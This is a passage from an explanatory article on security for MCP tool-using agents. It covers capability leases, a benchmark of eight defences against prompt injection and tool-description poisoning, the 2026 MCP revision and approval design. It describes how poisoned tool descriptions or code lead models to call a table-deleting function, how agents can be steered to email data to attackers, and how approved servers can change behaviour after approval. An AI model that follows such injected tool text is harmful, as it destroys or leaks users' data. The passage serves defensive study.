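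A remote server can also change the program it runs after the user has approved the server and the client has logged in. OAuth, the usual login standard for remote MCP servers, establishes that a client may use a service, but not which program will carry out a later call. *ACLE-MCP* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with capability leases, which are short-lived permits for one narrowly defined call.

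Take an agent that may update ticket T-17. Before the call, a verifier checks evidence about the program now running on the server. A separate service then issues a lease that names the caller, the expected program, the operation, the ticket and an expiry time. A gate in front of the tool checks the lease immediately before the tool runs. The rule is

Allow ⇒ OAuthOK ∧ FreshWorkload ∧ WithinBounds

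The gate allows a call only if the login is valid, a recent check matches the program now running, and the call stays within the lease. It blocks the call if the provider has replaced the program with an older, flawed version, or if the agent tries to update ticket T-18.

Ding and colleagues compared five set-ups on four ordinary tasks and six kinds of attack, with ten runs of each. Every set-up completed all the ordinary tasks.

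| Set-up | Attacks blocked | Time within which 95% of normal requests finished |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth only | 0% | 12.20 ms |
| Program checked once, at connection | 0% | 17.30 ms |
| Limits on the request and its order, but no check of the program | 83.33% | 11.06 ms |
| Short-lived permit with no check of the program | 66.67% | 11.57 ms |
| Full lease system | 100% | 15.34 ms |

The full system was about 3 milliseconds (25.7%) slower than OAuth alone. This figure is rough, because it comes from 40 normal requests per set-up and two of the set-ups with extra checks ran faster than OAuth alone. The verifier was a local simulation, so checks on real hardware could take much longer.

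The age of the last check matters more than the delay. When the system accepted only checks up to 50 milliseconds old, it blocked every attempt to swap the program between check and call. With a limit of 500 milliseconds it blocked 60% of attempts, and with a limit of five seconds it blocked none. A check made when the agent connects, perhaps hours before the call, would give almost no protection against this attack.

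Leases don't address prompt injection. If a poisoned description causes the model to write the wrong recipient and the host accepts it, the lease will authorise the wrong email. The design also assumes that the provider runs the gate honestly and that requests can't bypass it, so it protects users from a compromised program more than from a dishonest provider. For example, the developer of `postmark-mcp` could have run his own gate and listed the hostile program as the expected one.

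Single-use permits may not stop an agent from repeating an action. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (2026) describes agents that retry a failed step or resume after a crash and get a new permit for something the user authorised only once. It proposes keeping a lasting record of how much of the user's authorisation the agent has already used, regardless of which permit the agent presents.

### Eight defences on the same four models

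Most defences are evaluated on their own tests, which makes them hard to compare. Dolcetti and colleagues tested eight defences against the same three attacks on four small open models. The test set had 172 requests, each with several tools to choose from and one correct call. All three attacks were designed to make the model call a function with a neutral name whose code was written to delete a database table.

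The direct injection and the simple poisoning used the fake orders described earlier, the first in the user's request and the second in every tool description. A third attack, "renaming" poisoning, used the descriptions to direct the model to a variable in each tool's code, where the attacker had placed the order. This can work only if the model sees the code, which a company might allow for its internal tools.

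Three of the defences change what the model receives. One renames the tools and the variables in their code. Another converts the request and the tools into vectors and picks the tool with the closest match. The third has a model read each tool's code and write a new description from it. Each cell gives percentages for Qwen3 8B, Llama 3.2 3B, Granite 3.2 8B and Granite 3.3 8B, in that order:

| Defence | Correct calls, no attack | Direct injection succeeds | Simple poisoning succeeds | Renaming poisoning succeeds |
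|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92 / 66 / 84 / 78 | 94 / 58 / 56 / 0 | 95 / 23 / 12 / 51 | 74 / 2 / 1 / 0 |
| Renamed tools and variables | 92 / 48 / 84 / 80 | 87 / 87 / 55 / 0 | 94 / 38 / 28 / 19 | 35 / 3 / 0 / 0 |
| Closest match | 86 / 45 / 76 / 74 | 99 / 40 / 69 / 9 | 21 / 13 / 64 / 99 | 1 / 1 / 0 / 0 |
| Rewritten descriptions | 91 / 55 / 82 / 80 | 94 / 57 / 62 / 1 | 0 / 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 / 0 |

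Rewriting stopped both poisoning attacks on every model, because the attacker's text never reached the model that chose the tool. It also restored the agents' usefulness, raising Qwen3's rate of correct calls under simple poisoning from 4% to 92%. It did not stop the direct injection, which arrived in the user's request, and it reduced Llama's accuracy when there was no attack.

The method needs the tool's code, which a remote server doesn't have to reveal. An attacker might also hide text in the code to mislead the model that rewrites the description. Rewriting withstood the renaming attack, which put an instruction in the code, but that instruction targeted the agent rather than the rewriting model.

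The other two defences in the table gave inconsistent results. Choosing the closest match cut simple poisoning from 95% to 21% on Qwen3 but raised it from 51% to 99% on Granite 3.3. Renaming helped against the attack it was meant for on Qwen3 but made direct injection considerably worse on Llama. A developer who tested either defence on a single model could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

The fourth defence adds a secret mark to each legitimate tool's name. The software computes the mark with a key that the attacker doesn't have, and rejects any call whose tool name lacks the mark. The models still tried to call the hostile function, but the check blocked every attempt before the function ran. It also wrongly rejected 1% to 3% of legitimate calls on three models and 50% on Llama, because Llama often failed to copy the mark exactly.

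This is a strong result against unapproved functions, but the marks wouldn't stop shadowing, in which the agent uses a properly marked tool to send an email to the attacker's address. A hostile tool that the registry had accepted would also get a valid mark.

The last four defences use a separate model, Granite Guardian, to look for trouble. The attack columns give the share of successful attacks that each one detected, with ranges across the target models:

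| What the detector examines | False alarms, no attack | Direct injection | Simple poisoning | Renaming poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The request, for an attempted override | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Whether the call suits the request | 11–13% | 95–97% | 5–19% | 100% |
| The tools, for hostile content | 22% | 20–26% | 100% | 100% |
| Whether the tools suit the request | 47% | 100% | 44–54% | 0–50% |

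The detector for hostile tools caught all the poisoning but also flagged 22% of cases with no attack. The last detector flagged 43% of simple poisoning attempts and 47% of harmless cases, so it was no better than guessing against that attack.

Together, the request detector and rewritten descriptions would have handled all three attacks with few false alarms, but Dolcetti's team didn't test that combination. The results are good evidence that a defence can work against one attack and fail against another. But the attack texts were fixed and fairly crude, with conspicuous claims of authority, so the results are weak evidence of what would happen once attackers adapted.

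### What the July 2026 MCP revision changed

The latest MCP revision changes how clients and servers communicate more than whom they should trust. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), it removes sessions and the opening exchange between client and server. Each request now carries its own protocol version and the client's capabilities, so any copy of a server can answer it. The document lists no requirement to sign or pin tool definitions.

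Several changes do help security:

- Clients must check which login service sent an authorisation response, if the response names one, and must not reuse credentials with a different login service.
- Requests to remote servers carry the tool's name in a header. In its announcement, Model Context Protocol (2026) notes that a gateway can use this to authorise calls without reading the message body.
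- A server can pause a call and ask for more information, such as the user's confirmation before deleting data.
- A server's tool list must not differ between connections or change because of another request. It can still change over time, and it can vary with the caller's permissions.

The last rule should make tool lists easier to compare, but a hostile server can break it. To detect a rug pull, a client still has to store its own copy of the approved description. The new cache setting for tool lists only indicates how long a copy should stay fresh.

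The Model Context Protocol specification requires servers to validate inputs, control access, limit how often clients call tools, and sanitize their outputs. It only recommends that clients ask for confirmation on sensitive operations, show the user a tool's inputs, validate results before passing them to the model, and keep a log. In registry poisoning the server is malicious, so the user depends on the client's checks, which the specification leaves optional.

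Removing sessions also moves some state into the model's context. For instance, a shopping server now returns a short string, called a handle, that identifies a basket, and the model passes it back in later calls. Kale argues that anyone who can read or plant the handle through prompt injection has a valid credential.

That is true if a server accepts the handle as proof of permission. Under the specification's guidance, a server with a login should treat the handle only as a name and check the caller's permission on every call. A server without a login has to rely on the handle being hard to guess and short-lived. This guidance isn't binding, so Kale's warning applies to any developer who skips it. Even a server that follows the guidance is exposed if an injection makes the user's own agent empty the basket, because that agent has permission to do so.

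### What a person can check

Human approval can catch mistakes that the software has no rule for, if the person sees the relevant detail. In the Oslo example, the user would recognise an address that isn't theirs. But they can't detect a recipient that the server adds after approval, as `postmark-mcp` did, and they may not know whether a coding agent has chosen the right package.

Applications differ in whether the user must approve a tool call before it runs. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) describes two chat programs. NextChat sends the model's request straight to the tool and only logs it, while ChatMCP opens a dialog that stays open until the user allows or cancels the call.

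If an agent asks the user to approve every call, the user may stop reading the prompts before a hostile call appears. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent makes 200 calls a day and one in 10,000 is hostile. The user would then see a hostile call only once every 50 days on average.

Many applications therefore request approval for only some calls. The Model Context Protocol's March post on tool labels describes how a client might run a read-only tool from a trusted server automatically but request approval before running a destructive one. At that time, no client showed the labels in its approval prompts, and most trusted a server once it was installed. A read-only label also does not rule out data theft, because a tool can leak data by fetching a page.

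The post recommends considering the whole session instead. It draws on what Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with outsiders. An agent with all three can read a secret and then follow a hostile page's instructions to send it out, even if each tool is harmless by itself. A client could let the agent work freely until it had read both private data and outside text, then require approval for any call that could send data out. Users would see fewer approval prompts, and only when an attack could do real damage.

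When calls run automatically, the user can't stop such a call. According to the post, developers of autonomous agents see confirmations as friction and rely on sandboxes. A sandbox can keep an agent away from private files and unknown websites, but an email service has to accept many addresses to be useful. A better compromise for the Oslo agent would be to send mail to the user's own address automatically and show the full recipient list whenever it includes anyone else.
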